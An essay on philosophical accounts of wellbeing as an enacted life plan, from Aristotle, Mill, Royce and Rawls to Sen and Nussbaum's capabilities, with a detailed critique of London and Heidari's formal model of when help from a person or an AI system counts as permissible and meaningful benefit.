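# Wellbeing as an enacted life plan, and how to tell whether a person has been helped

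## What it means for a good life to be an enacted plan

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers use the word more broadly than clinicians do, since health is only part of what makes a life go well. They also distinguish what is good for someone from what is simply good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the giver.

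On one view of wellbeing, a person's life goes well when she enacts, or lives out, a plan of her own. The plan consists of her considered goals, values and ideals, along with their priorities. It guides her life, and she can revise it. The view matters to anyone who wants to help someone else, such as a doctor, a social worker or a friend, because it makes the other person's plan the standard for whether the help worked.

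### Pleasure, desire and fixed lists

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. One objection is that, on this single scale, an oyster that felt a very faint pleasure for long enough would have a better life than a person who lived eighty full years. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised another objection in 1974. He imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user whatever experiences she would most value, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that they are unreal. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. Philosophers still disagree about this, and hedonists can reply that it is just a common-sense intuition, which we may have because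 people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it.

Desire theories get the machine case right, since the desire to write a novel stays unsatisfied there. Economists also liked them, as choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to observe. But a desire theory needs a way to decide which desires count, because a furious teenager holding a gun to his own head wants, at that moment, to pull the trigger. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life doesn't solve this problem. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, which the addict then satisfies. Taking it satisfies a great many desires with no obvious benefit. Desire theorists have responded by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and then by asking what a person would want if she were fully informed. These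 two changes bring a desire theory close to the plan view.

Fixed-list theories, which philosophers usually call objective list theories, name goods such as knowledge and friendship that benefit everyone, whatever their plans. Some theorists explain the list by human nature. They say knowledge is good for people because acquiring it perfects the kind of being they are. Others think the items need have nothing in common except that each makes a life go better. The most common objection is that these theories are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. A life plan can contain every item on such a list, but defenders of the plan view deny that the items benefit a person independently of her plan.

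### Aristotle, Mill and Royce

In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that everyone who can live by their own decisions should set some aim for living finely, "be it honour or reputation or wealth or education", and look to it in everything they do. He thinks it very foolish not to. He then asks in which of our goals living well really consists, and the candidates he takes seriously are wisdom, virtue and pleasure. So he thinks a life should have a governing aim, but he doesn't think that any considered aim will do.

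In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill stressed the importance of choosing one's own plan of life. He wrote that anyone who lets the world choose his plan for him needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation" (quoted in Steinfath, *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, 2023). If Mill is right, a helper who picks an excellent plan for someone has still taken something away from her.

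The American philosopher Josiah Royce went further and made the plan part of what a person is. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), he defined a person as "a human life lived according to a plan". He observed that when a man is asked who he is, his name is a mere tag, and he only starts to answer properly when he mentions his calling. Royce thought a human being with no purposes at all would be an organism and "no personality". He did not require people to be able to state their plans, because many show their purposes only in deeds, and even trying to find a purpose gives a life some unity. He also insisted that a life never fully matches its plan. For example, no single ruling can fulfil a judge's ideal of what a judge should be, so the judge always has more to do. Royce's theory is about selfhood and conscience rather than wellbeing, but John Rawls adopted his phrase and built a theory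 of a person's good around it.

### Rawls's rational plan

Rawls needed an account of what is good for a person to develop his theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book, Rawls (1999) calls this account "goodness as rationality". He starts with simple things. A good watch has the properties that it is rational to want in a watch, which depend on what the wearer needs it for. In general, a good X for some person has the properties that it is rational for that person to want in an X, given her interests and aims. The formula is morally neutral, so even an assassin can be good as an assassin.

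So far it takes the person's aims as given. The last step applies the same test to the aims, by way of the plan they belong to. A plan of life is rational for a person if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is consistent with the principles of rational choice, applied to all the relevant features of her situation.
2. Among the plans that meet the first condition, it is the one she would choose with "full deliberative rationality", that is, knowing the relevant facts and having thought carefully about the consequences.

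Her particular interests and aims are rational when this plan encourages them and provides for them.

Rawls illustrates the principles of rational choice with the example of planning a holiday. The principle of effective means is to achieve a given end using as little as possible, or to achieve as much of the end as the available means allow. The principle of inclusiveness is to prefer a plan that achieves everything another does and more. If a traveller can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and more, she should go to Paris. The principle of greater likelihood is to prefer, between two plans with roughly the same aims, the one that gives some aims a better chance and none a worse one. Rawls calls all three "counting principles" because they involve no judgment of how much the traveller wants each thing.

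Rawls himself raises an objection to applying inclusiveness to a whole life. A young woman who never takes up music will never have the desires that music would have given her, so it isn't clear what she is missing. He first answers by supposing that happiness depends partly on the proportion of one's aims that one achieves. Someone who achieves three aims out of four then does better if she adds a fifth and achieves it, since four out of five is a larger proportion. The gain disappears only if the smaller plan was already certain to succeed in full. His second answer, which seems to me the stronger, relies on an assumption he calls the Aristotelian Principle. It holds that people enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more intricate, so someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess.

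The proportion depends on how finely she divides her aims, and Rawls concedes that the principles take aims "as we are inclined to describe them".

The counting principles leave most serious choices open. A traveller who wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum cannot use them to decide between Rome and Paris. They leave her with a "maximal class" of plans, none better or worse than another. Rawls adds that every plan in the class is superior to every plan outside it, but his principles don't establish this. A good plan for a life in the law is better than a mediocre one, but a plan for a life at sea may be neither better nor worse than either. A person could avoid the difficulty by making everything serve one dominant end, such as pleasure or the glory of God, and calculating which choice serves it best. Rawls thinks this inhuman, because people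 have many different aims and so their good is of many kinds too. At some point, a person just has to decide what she wants most.

That decision would settle her good if she made it with deliberative rationality, an idea Rawls adapts from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. The ideal chooser has complete and accurate information, reasons without error, and imagines what carrying out each plan would be like. She also examines her desires. A mathematician who hopes to prove that π is an algebraic number will give up that aim once he learns that π is not algebraic, and an aversion picked up by accident in childhood may fade once the person sees where it came from. The ideal chooser also gives every part of her life equal importance, and does not discount an aim merely because it lies in the future.

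No real person chooses this way, so Rawls distinguishes two kinds of rational plan. The objectively rational plan is the one a person would choose with full information, and it determines her real good. The subjectively rational plan is the best she can do with what she knows. If her subjectively rational plan turns out badly, she has been unlucky but has no reason to reproach herself. Rawls also doesn't want people to deliberate forever, since thinking takes time and effort and a satisfactory plan is often good enough.

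These definitions imply almost nothing about what a good life contains, and Rawls accepts this. He imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. One would first look for another explanation, perhaps a neurosis. But if this is the man's nature and it can't feasibly be changed, then a plan centred on counting grass determines his good. People who believe in a fixed list of goods tend to think this refutes the theory. It is hard to see what further argument would persuade either side.

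For Rawls, a rational plan is a hierarchy, with lasting and general aims at the top and subplans that the person fills in later. It makes some provision even for old age and death, but it is less detailed about the more distant future. She knows that she will want to eat in ten years, for example, but need not decide now what to eat. Where she is unsure what she will want later, she should keep the alternatives open. Changing a subplan usually leaves the main aims intact, though she can change those too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* lists the power to revise one's ends among the basic powers that Rawls ascribes to persons.

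Rawls allows that someone who never plans might still live happily by following his inclinations, if by great luck he found the way of living that he would have chosen on full reflection. The rational plan is then the standard for judging whether he really was lucky or only thinks so. This extends the theory to people who never planned, but it also means that the plan that determines a person's good may be one she has never held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents an argument against theories that appeal to such hypothetical desires. If a woman would want something only if she were better informed, then giving it to her now satisfies no desire she has. Anyone who still counts it as a benefit has in effect adopted a fixed-list theory, and is using her hypothetical desires as evidence of what belongs on the list. Rawls is open to this objection wherever a person's ideal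 plan differs from her actual one. The difference also matters in practice, because a helper can ask a person about the plan he has but can only guess at the one he would have on full reflection.

For Rawls, a person is happy when they are carrying out a rational plan more or less successfully, in more or less favourable conditions, and have well-founded confidence that the success will last. Happiness therefore has an outer part, the achievement, and an inner part, the state of mind. *Happiness* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, stresses that this definition is objective. The person's beliefs that the plan is rational, that it is going well and that it will continue to go well must all be true, so a man in a fool's paradise is not happy. Rawls admits that his case for the objective definition is not strictly an argument, and that it depends on whether the moral theory around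 it is sound. He also denies that happiness has to be among a person's goals. Saints and heroes aim at other people's good or at a cause, and are happy when their plans succeed.

This account of a good life also gives a definition of help. Rawls calls an act beneficent if we are free to do it or not, and if it both advances and is meant to advance another person's rational plan. A well-meant act that doesn't advance the plan is therefore not beneficent, even if it benefits the person in some other way.

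Rawls left the detailed account out of his later writings because, according to *Plan of life* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), it is neither compatible with a purely political conception of justice nor necessary for one. In those writings he supposes only that citizens have a rational plan "at least in an intuitive way". This reason concerns what a theory of justice may assume, and doesn't count against the account as a view of what is good for an individual.

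### Why people make plans

Rawls says more about how to judge a plan than about why anyone would make one. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, has spent much of his career on the second question. As Steinfath summarises him, plans solve three problems of coordination. A person has more desires than she can satisfy at once, so she has to rank them. She also has to spread their satisfaction over time, which may mean putting off something urgent for something more important. And she has to fit her actions to other people's.

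Plans can do this because they are commitments, and adopting one settles some questions. Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, gives the example of Timna, who plans to study for the next couple of hours and so doesn't need to think about films or the gym. A plan typically starts out sketchy, and she has to fill in the details when the time comes. She has to be able to carry it out alongside her other plans, and it has to make sense given what she believes about the world. Once she has adopted it, she needs a special reason to give it up.

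Bratman originally explained that people stick to plans because human minds are limited and cannot reconsider everything all the time. He came to find this insufficient, because a person who sticks to her plan on the ground that doing so is generally wise looks merely stubborn when reconsidering would clearly improve her choice. So he added that planning is part of how people govern themselves, and that a decision counts as fully someone's own partly because it fits the plans and policies she has adopted. Bratman does not extend the theory to plans for a whole life, so his work does not show that a good life needs one. It does explain how a plan differs from a list of wishes, in that other people can rely on a plan and help with it.

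### Having a plan, having the means, and living it

For the next few years, a nurse's life plan might be to train as a midwife while staying close to her ageing father. Her means are a place on a course, money for the fees, free time and decent health. She enacts the plan when she actually delivers babies and sees her father.

People often have only some of what an enacted plan requires. The nurse may have a plan but no money, while a colleague has money but no idea what to do with it. Or the nurse may win a scholarship and never use it, because she loses her nerve or because the only course is four hundred miles from her father. Aristotle warned against confusing a thing with its necessary conditions, using health as an example. Breathing is necessary for doing anything at all, and a walk after dinner is more closely connected with good physical condition, but neither is health itself. He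 thought that disputes about happiness arise because some people mistake its necessary conditions for parts of it.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed terms for what people can do with their resources and what they actually achieve. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as reading, being healthy or having friends. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, given one's resources, abilities and society. For example, a newspaper delivered to a man's door is a resource. He has the capability to read it only if he has learned to read, owns the glasses he needs, and lives among people who will not punish him for reading it. He achieves the functioning when he reads it. If two neighbours leave the paper unopened, one because he never learned to read and the other because he prefers the radio, they differ in capability even though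 neither achieves the functioning.

Functionings and capabilities are both different from enactment. A woman who reads contracts all day in a job she hates has the functioning of reading, but she may be making no progress on her plan. The capability to study midwifery matters a great deal to the nurse but not at all to a neighbour who wants to farm. We can't judge how a person's life is going from a list of functionings and capabilities unless we also know their plan.

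### The measurement problem

If each person's plan sets the standard for her life, it is hard to say what a helper should measure. Rawls saw this difficulty and chose not to measure success at all. Once the institutions are just, he writes, "no questions are asked about the totals of satisfaction". He instead compares people's positions by their "primary goods", the liberties, opportunities, income and other all-purpose means that almost any plan requires. He argues that reasonable people can agree on how to measure these goods, but not on how to estimate success in carrying out plans, and still less on what the plans are worth.

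That position is defensible for someone designing a constitution, but it is less useful to someone who has helped the nurse and wants to know whether the help did her any good. The helper can add up the scholarship money, which is easy to count and compare between people, but money is a condition for carrying out the plan, not part of carrying it out. She can check whether the nurse qualified as a midwife, but miss that the nurse hardly saw her father for three years. She can ask whether the nurse is satisfied, but a person whose satisfaction rested on false beliefs would also say yes. If she then helps the man who counts blades of grass, she will need different questions and will have no obvious way to tell which of the two she helped more.

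## A formal model of help measured against a person's own plan

The nurse's helper can ask whether the scholarship left the nurse better able to live by her own plan, without knowing how well the nurse's whole life is going. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) expresses this question as a set of formulas, and is the most exact statement of the plan view as it applies to help. Alex John London, a philosopher, and Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, wrote it for people who design AI systems, partly because roughly half of the existing frameworks for ethical AI don't mention benefit. The helper in their formulas can also be a person, so the model covers scholarships and favours from friends too.

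The formulas below come from the 2023 preprint. *Minds and Machines* published the article in 2024 (London and Heidari, 2024), and the published abstract describes the same structure, with two necessary conditions for a morally permissible interaction and two sufficient conditions for meaningful benefit.

### From resources to options

The model puts Sen's ideas about resources and functionings into symbols. One of London and Heidari's examples is an older woman who likes to choose her own books. Her resources include her money, the books on her shelves and the books in the local library. Information, such as how to use a device or that a job is open, is also a resource. Let x be one bundle of resources, and X all the bundles she could get in practice, whether by buying things or by using an institution such as the library.

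Her personal characteristics, c, include her eyesight, her knowledge of written English and her physical strength. In another of London and Heidari's examples, a two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but becomes less safe as their legs weaken. Social conditions, s, include whether a library is within reach and whether custom allows her to go there. London and Heidari added this term to Sen's version of the formula, which had no separate term for society.

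Finally, she has to do something with what she has. They call this a pattern of use, f. Together these produce b, a list of functionings:

b = f(x; s, c)

At the moment of choice she can pick x and f, but she has to take c and s as they are. Over a longer period she can change c and s too. An adult can acquire the skill of reading a second language by practising with a teacher, and she may change her social conditions by moving house or joining a protest.

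All the lists of functionings she could bring about form the set Q:

Q = { b : b = f(x; s, c) for some available f and some x in X }

Each member of Q is an "option", meaning a whole combination of things she does and is, such as living alone, reading every evening and seeing friends on Sundays.

The formula shows several ways to help her read. A gift of money enlarges X, a cataract operation changes c, and a new bus route to the library changes s. London and Heidari say that choosing which of these to change is always an ethical question. All three changes are only means, though, and Austin made the same point about assistive technology in the journal *Societies*. After interviewing leading figures in the field and users, Austin argued that such technology is a way to achieve what its users value.

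### The basic minimum

Some of a person's options may be terrible, but London and Heidari hold that everyone has a claim to at least one option above a basic minimum, because people need that much to form, pursue and revise any plan.

To put this into the model, they use a function r that rates each option on a set of basic capabilities. For the set they point to Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment, so r(b) could be a list of ten numbers. Another list, θ, gives the minimum acceptable level of each. The options that reach every minimum at once form the set Q*:

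Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ⪰ θ }

The sign ⪰ means "at least as high on every item". The sign ≻ means dominance, which is "at least as high on every item and higher on at least one". London and Heidari call Q* a person's "real freedom", to distinguish it from the plain freedom Q represents.

The minimum is the same in rich and poor societies, but it varies with personal characteristics. A person with a profound disability, for example, may be unable to gain as much control over her environment as other people can.

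### Goals and maximal options

Two people can have the same Q and Q* and want very different lives. London and Heidari compare a writer, who values long quiet hours at a computer, with someone who works only for the money and is happiest camping and fishing. So London and Heidari need another function, v, which rates each option on each of the person's goals. If someone's goals are a career and a family, v(b) is a pair of ratings.

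The activities that get their own rating differ from person to person. Fishing may be a goal in itself for one camper, while for another it is one of several ways to be close to nature and counts only through the rating for that goal. If the river dries up, the second camper can walk in the hills instead, but walking won't replace what the first camper has lost.

The ratings in v represent the person's considered values, meaning what she cares about on informed reflection. London and Heidari use u for any other preferences she might choose by. The difference is usually harmless, because everyday preferences largely agree with considered values, and choosing between a wooden and a mechanical pencil doesn't require a life plan. But when the choice is momentous and u conflicts with v, London and Heidari describe choosing by u as a breakdown in agency. A person's choices are therefore imperfect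 evidence of v. For example, a writer who has watched television every evening this winter may still care more about her novel.

Sen's own valuation function gives each option a single number. London and Heidari use a list (a vector) instead, because using a single number requires two assumptions that many people reject. The first is that every part of a life can be measured on the same scale, which value pluralists deny. The second is that trading one part of a life for another is never wrong in itself. Kantians deny this because they think it wrong to put the worth of persons on the same scale as the worth of things. A vector requires neither assumption, and it still works for someone who values everything on one scale, since her vector has one entry.

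The price is that many pairs of options go unranked. One option is better than another only if it dominates it, and often neither does. So there may be no best option, only a set of maximal options that no other available option dominates:

M(Q, v) = { b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) ≻ v(b) }

London and Heidari call these "maximal life plans". The name is a little confusing, because the person's goals and values make up her plan, while the members of M are ways of living by it. M is close to Rawls's "maximal class" of plans.

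Suppose a writer has two goals, her writing and her family, and rates her three options out of ten on each:

- A, a job at a distant university with plenty of time to write: (8, 3)
- B, part-time work near home: (5, 6)
- C, a full-time office job near home: (4, 5)

B dominates C because it is better for both goals. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and C doesn't dominate either, so A and B are the maximal options. London and Heidari use a similar pair of ratings to explain v, and add that they do not recommend reducing real life plans to two scores.

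In most cases the maximal options also lie above the basic minimum, since people who lose their health or their freedom usually can't carry out their plans either. But suppose the job at the distant university leaves the writer so little sleep that her health falls below the minimum. Then A is in M but not in Q*. If B is a healthy alternative and she prefers A anyway, London and Heidari would say that A reflects her own idea of a good life, and that respect for her counts against forcing her to rest. If every option open to her were this exhausting, she would lack something that society owes her. An observer who looked only at her health couldn't tell these two cases apart.

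### When an interaction is permissible

In the model, an interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes someone's accessible resources, characteristics or social conditions. A prime mark denotes the state after the interaction, so Q′ is the set of options the person then has. London and Heidari give two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet.

The minimum condition is that a person who had at least one option above the basic minimum must still have one:

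If Q* ≠ ∅, then Q*′ ≠ ∅

The life-plan condition is that, for each of her maximal options, she must afterwards have some option that is at least as good for every one of her goals:

For every b in M(Q, v) there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b)

The model also defines five moral wrongs (unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination), most of which usually break the life-plan condition.

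London and Heidari made the minimum condition weak on purpose. Someone may reasonably trade a few good options for something else, as long as she stays above the minimum. The condition does not cover people who had no option above the minimum, though London and Heidari add in a footnote that the least one owes them is not to worsen their access to the basic capabilities.

London and Heidari's minimum condition also has a gap they can't have intended, because the minimum depends on a person's characteristics, which an interaction can change. If a careless driver leaves a pedestrian profoundly disabled, and her minimum falls to fit her disability, she may still have options above it. The driver would then have met the condition, although London and Heidari expect physical harm to violate it. They could close the gap by holding the minimum at its level before the interaction.

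The life-plan condition has the opposite fault of ruling out too much. Suppose the writer would have got the university job if a rival hadn't applied and won it. The rival has removed A from her options and put nothing as good in its place, so on a literal reading the rival acted impermissibly, which hardly anyone would accept. London and Heidari also allow that society can reasonably take steps to stop people climbing steep mountains without safety gear, even though that may be what a climber most wants. The condition seems to need an exception for people who have a right to do what they did. Their definition of coercion already has one, since it covers only threats that the threatener had no independent right to carry out.

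### Trivial and meaningful benefit

An interaction can be permissible without doing anyone any good, so London and Heidari define benefit separately. All their definitions require that every old option have a new one at least as good, and that at least one old option have a new one that is better. The definitions differ in which options they compare and by what standard.

Weak benefit compares all of a person's options by her everyday preferences, u:

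For every b in Q there is a b′ in Q′ with u(b′) ⪰ u(b), and for some b in Q there is a b′ in Q′ with u(b′) ≻ u(b)

London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that plays music on a spoken command. The owner can now hear a song without first reaching for her phone, which she couldn't do before. Some people enjoy that, but for many it does nothing for their basic capabilities or the goals they care about. In those cases, London and Heidari call the benefit trivial. London made the point more bluntly in Carnegie Mellon University's news article about the model: "How many people bought an Alexa and don't use it anymore?"

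Weak benefit is so easy to provide that almost any product will provide it to somebody. London and Heidari worry that buyers who hear about a product's benefits will expect more than this. London also told the university that developers without a good account of the human good tend to adopt a proxy for it, and that a system can satisfy the proxy while giving users something trivial or even harming them.

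Meaningful benefit, which London and Heidari also call assistance, comes in two forms. Help through real freedom improves someone's options above the basic minimum. The formula is the same, with Q* in place of Q and the basic-capability ratings r in place of u:

For every b in Q* there is a b′ in Q*′ with r(b′) ⪰ r(b), and for some b in Q* there is a b′ in Q*′ with r(b′) ≻ r(b)

Their examples include AI systems that find victims in collapsed buildings or plan routes for supplies after an earthquake.

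Help through advancing a life plan improves on the person's maximal options, as she rates them herself:

For every b in M(Q, v) there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b), and for some b in M(Q, v) there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≻ v(b)

The preprint adds a subscript θ to the comparison signs in both formulas. For real freedom, the subscript marks a comparison that has to take account of the minimums. The preprint doesn't explain what it means for a person's own goals, so ordinary dominance is the natural reading there.

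The first half of this last formula is the life-plan condition, so anything that helps in this way meets that condition. It may still break the minimum condition. For example, a drug that let the writer work through the night might raise her ratings for writing without lowering those for family, but ruin her health so badly that she had no option left above the minimum.

London and Heidari say that once a person can reach every basic minimum, one should generally judge help by her plan and no longer by Q*. They give the example of a small business owner who can't afford custom software and uses generative AI to build web pages. If the success of the business is central to her plan, the AI gives her a meaningful benefit. They also describe an older adult in early cognitive decline who has trouble with the shopping and keeps buying the same items twice. An AI system could plan meals within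 her budget and guide her through the cooking. This would meaningfully help someone who cooks for creative pleasure, and also someone who finds cooking a chore but has to manage it to stay independent. It would do little for someone who manages well already and doesn't care what he eats. So we can't sort devices into trivial and meaningful without knowing who will use them.

This is also London and Heidari's main complaint about an earlier formal model from robotics, by Newman and colleagues. In that model, assistance means that a human and a robot bring about a goal that the human has set, so a robot that helps with a trivial goal still counts as assisting. London and Heidari make a similar complaint about accounts that count it as assistance simply to make up for something a person can't do. In their view, this has to enable her to pursue projects that matter to her.

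### Testing the definition on the writer

Consider three changes to the writer's options.

| Change | Options afterwards | Meets the life-plan condition? | Helps to advance her plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A improves to (9, 3) | (9, 3), B, C | Yes | Yes |
| (10, 4) appears and B disappears | A, C, (10, 4) | No | No |
| (7, 5) appears | A, B, C, (7, 5) | Yes | Not by the formula |

The first change might come from a dictation device that lets her write faster in the same hours. The improved A is better for writing than the old A and no worse for family, and she keeps B, so the device helps her.

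For the second change, suppose her husband accepts a job abroad for both of them without asking her. She would write more there than she could at the distant university, and the family would see a little more of her. But he has already given notice on their house and on her part-time job, so she can no longer choose B. B gave her a 6 for family, and the best she can now get is C's 5. The move therefore fails the life-plan condition, even though C is better than A for both goals. If he had found the job and left her free to refuse it, she would still have B and he would have helped her.

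Adding up the ratings would give the opposite verdict, but that verdict depends on how the writer happened to number her scale. A and B each total 11, and the new option totals 14. Dominance uses only the order of the ratings for each goal, so she could change B's family rating from 6 to 12 without changing any comparison in the model. B's total would then be 17, and the move abroad would lower the best total from 17 to 14. Using the totals would require showing that a point of writing is worth a point of family, which her ratings don't establish.

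In the third change, the awkward one, a university nearer home offers her a post that she rates (7, 5), and she keeps all her old options. The new post is better than A for family but worse for writing, and better than B for writing but worse for family. It dominates C, but C was never one of her maximal options. Since the post dominates neither A nor B, by the formula the offer doesn't help her.

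London and Heidari's explanation of the formula suggests the opposite. They write that an interaction can help by introducing "a new way of enacting the agent's life plan" without reducing the alternatives. The nearby post does this, increasing the number of her maximal options from two to three. She might well choose it as a compromise between two lives that would each mean giving up too much.

The formula could be changed to match the explanation. Its second half would then require only that she gains an option that no old option equals or beats for every goal. The nearby post and the improved A would pass, and leaving everything as it was would fail. But an option rated (8.1, 0) would also pass, and few people would be grateful for it, since it offers only slightly more writing than A and no family life.

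The strict formula leaves out some real help, while the looser one counts some nearly worthless options as help. The looser one fits better with the rest of the model, where the choice among maximal options belongs to the person. If that choice matters enough that nobody may take B away from her, it is odd to say that she gains nothing from a third maximal option.

The model also makes no use of priorities, although London and Heidari accept that acting on them is often essential to pursuing a plan. If the writer in the example says that her writing matters far more to her than time with her family, the ratings stay the same and A and B remain unranked. The model can represent someone who weighs everything on one scale and someone who only compares her goals one at a time. Most people are probably somewhere in between, with a fair idea of which goals come first but no exact rate at which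 they would trade one for another.

### Two slips in the other definitions

A simpler problem with the formula for weak benefit is that doing nothing can satisfy it. Suppose the writer's everyday preferences also rank B above C, and nobody changes anything. Every old option has a new one at least as good, namely itself, and C has a better one, B. By the formula, anyone who prefers one of her options to another receives a weak benefit even if nothing changes. The definition of help through advancing a life plan avoids this because it starts from the maximal options, which by definition nothing in Q dominates. The same restriction would repair weak benefit.

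The formula for help through real freedom fails in a more important case. Suppose a woman is stranded by a flood, and there are only two basic capabilities, shelter and health, each with a minimum of 5. The best she can do is (2, 7), so she has no option above both minimums and Q* is empty. Then a rescue boat takes her to a place where she can have (6, 7). The second half of the formula requires a new member of Q* that improves on an old one. There were no old members, so by the formula the rescue did not help her.

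But London and Heidari say that the most significant benefits are those that bring someone above a minimum she couldn't reach before. Before she is helped, her Q* is empty, because an option has to meet every minimum to belong to it. So the formula excludes the cases they rank highest. Adding a rule that filling an empty Q* counts as help wouldn't be enough. Someone who had neither shelter nor medical care and now has shelter has clearly received some help, but her Q* is still empty because she is still below one minimum.

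A better repair would be to compare the best of all the flood victim's options, in and out of Q*, and to ignore anything above the minimum. Her (2, 7) then counts as (2, 5) and her new option as (5, 5), which is an improvement. This would also fit their view that a person's own plan is what matters above the minimum.

Both errors are in the algebra, and correcting them does not change London and Heidari's idea. In the case of the nearby post, however, one has to decide what help is before writing the formula.

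### The limits that London and Heidari set

For simplicity, the model is limited to adults who are competent to make their own decisions. So it doesn't cover how to help a child, who doesn't yet have a considered plan.

It also describes people's options only at the time of the interaction, not how those options develop over a life. London and Heidari say the choice of time span is itself ethically significant, but leave it aside. This matters a good deal for preventive help. Suppose the older cook gets her meal planner just before her memory begins to fail, and it works perfectly. Her options are as good afterwards as they were before, so by the formula it hasn't helped her. The planner prevented a loss, which the formulas could capture if Q stood for the options she would have had without it. The helper would then have to estimate those options, which is harder than observing the ones she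 had before.

The model also holds the person's values, v, fixed, and London and Heidari leave changes in them to later work. They apply all their criteria to the options a person has before she chooses, not to the life she then leads.

They designed the model for individuals, although they think it could extend to a mass-market product by using the average life plan of its users. They warn that such a product could help many people but still help the wrong ones, such as those who were already privileged. The model has no rule for deciding whose interests come first. The helper also can't use it to work out whether she did more for the nurse or for the man who counts blades of grass, because each person's ratings apply only to that person's own goals and the definitions give only a yes or no.

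London and Heidari intend the model to give AI experts and ethicists a common vocabulary, not to be run as software. They admit that the formulas might tempt people to automate the checks, and they expect serious technical and ethical difficulties if anyone tries. Other researchers have used the capability approach for more practical purposes. For example, *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) applies it to the ethical auditing of AI tools in medicine.

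Even someone who wants to use only the model's vocabulary has to specify v for a real person, and the model includes no procedure for that. London and Heidari think a helper's estimate of another person's values will often be wrong. They see their work as complementing design methods that involve asking people what they value, and Heidari advises developers to learn about their users' life plans from the earliest stages of design.

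## The case for a fixed list of goods

A helper who uses London and Heidari's model may misjudge what a person values, and she can't compare the help she gives to people with different plans. A fixed list reduces both problems. If health, knowledge and friendship are good for everyone, she can check how much the nurse and the man who counts blades of grass have of each, without asking about their aims.

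A fixed list can also reveal problems that don't show up in a person's own plan. People who have been poor or badly treated for a long time often stop wanting what they can't get. A helper who asks them only about their own goals may find that they are meeting those goals, and miss what they lack.

### Goods that don't depend on a plan

One argument for a list starts from the claim that people want things because they think them good. Aristotle wrote that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his remark against desire theories. Someone wants to write a great novel, for example, because she already thinks it is worth writing. The same argument works against plan theories. The nurse put midwifery into her plan because she already thought it worth doing, so it seems odd to say that it is good because it is in her plan.

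A plan theorist can reply that delivering babies is worth doing whoever does it, and that farming is just as worthwhile, but that the nurse's plan explains why midwifery is good for her in particular. But a theorist who says this concedes that some aims are worth pursuing before anyone adopts them, and therefore that a person could build a life around an aim that isn't worth pursuing.

The encyclopedia also describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either job, so he stays, though his life might have gone better outside. A list theorist can explain why, for instance by saying that he might have made closer friends there. A plan theorist has to ask what the monk would have wanted if he had known more.

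List theorists disagree about what to include. The legal philosopher John Finnis, quoted in London's *For the Common Good* (2022), names life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion and freedom in practical reasonableness. The psychologist Martin Seligman names positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Only friendship is clearly on both lists. Aristotle's test is that the list must leave nothing out, so anyone who can name a further good has shown that it is too short, but the test doesn't settle whether religion belongs there. List theorists ultimately rely on reflective judgment, and they can fairly say that hedonists and desire theorists do too. The difficulty is worse for a helper than for a philosopher, because the helper would be acting on her own judgment about someone else's life.

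List theorists have several answers to the charge of elitism. A theory can be elitist and still be true. A theory of wellbeing also has no direct moral implications, so someone can believe that opera makes lives better and that nobody should be made to attend it. List theorists can also put autonomy on the list, so that living by one's own considered choices is one of the goods.

Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. For most people this has nearly the same implications as the plan view. The two theories differ in the case of the man who counts blades of grass, because on a hybrid theory counting benefits him only through something on the list, such as the pleasure he takes in it.

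### What society owes everyone

Nussbaum's list answers a different question. She asks what a government must secure for every citizen if they are all to live with dignity, and she names ten central capabilities:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health, including enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from violence, and having choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
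4. Senses, imagination and thought, developed by an adequate education.
5. Emotions: loving and grieving without constant fear.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and reflecting critically on how to plan one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with others, and being respected by them as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work.

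The sixth item on Nussbaum's list is the ability to have a life plan. She gives it a special place, along with affiliation, because she thinks people should be able to pursue all the other items in a way they have thought through for themselves. So a defender of the plan view can accept much of her list.

Nussbaum lists capabilities rather than functionings because people may have good reasons not to use what they are owed. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* points out that a person who is fasting eats no more than one who is starving, but the fasting person could choose to eat.

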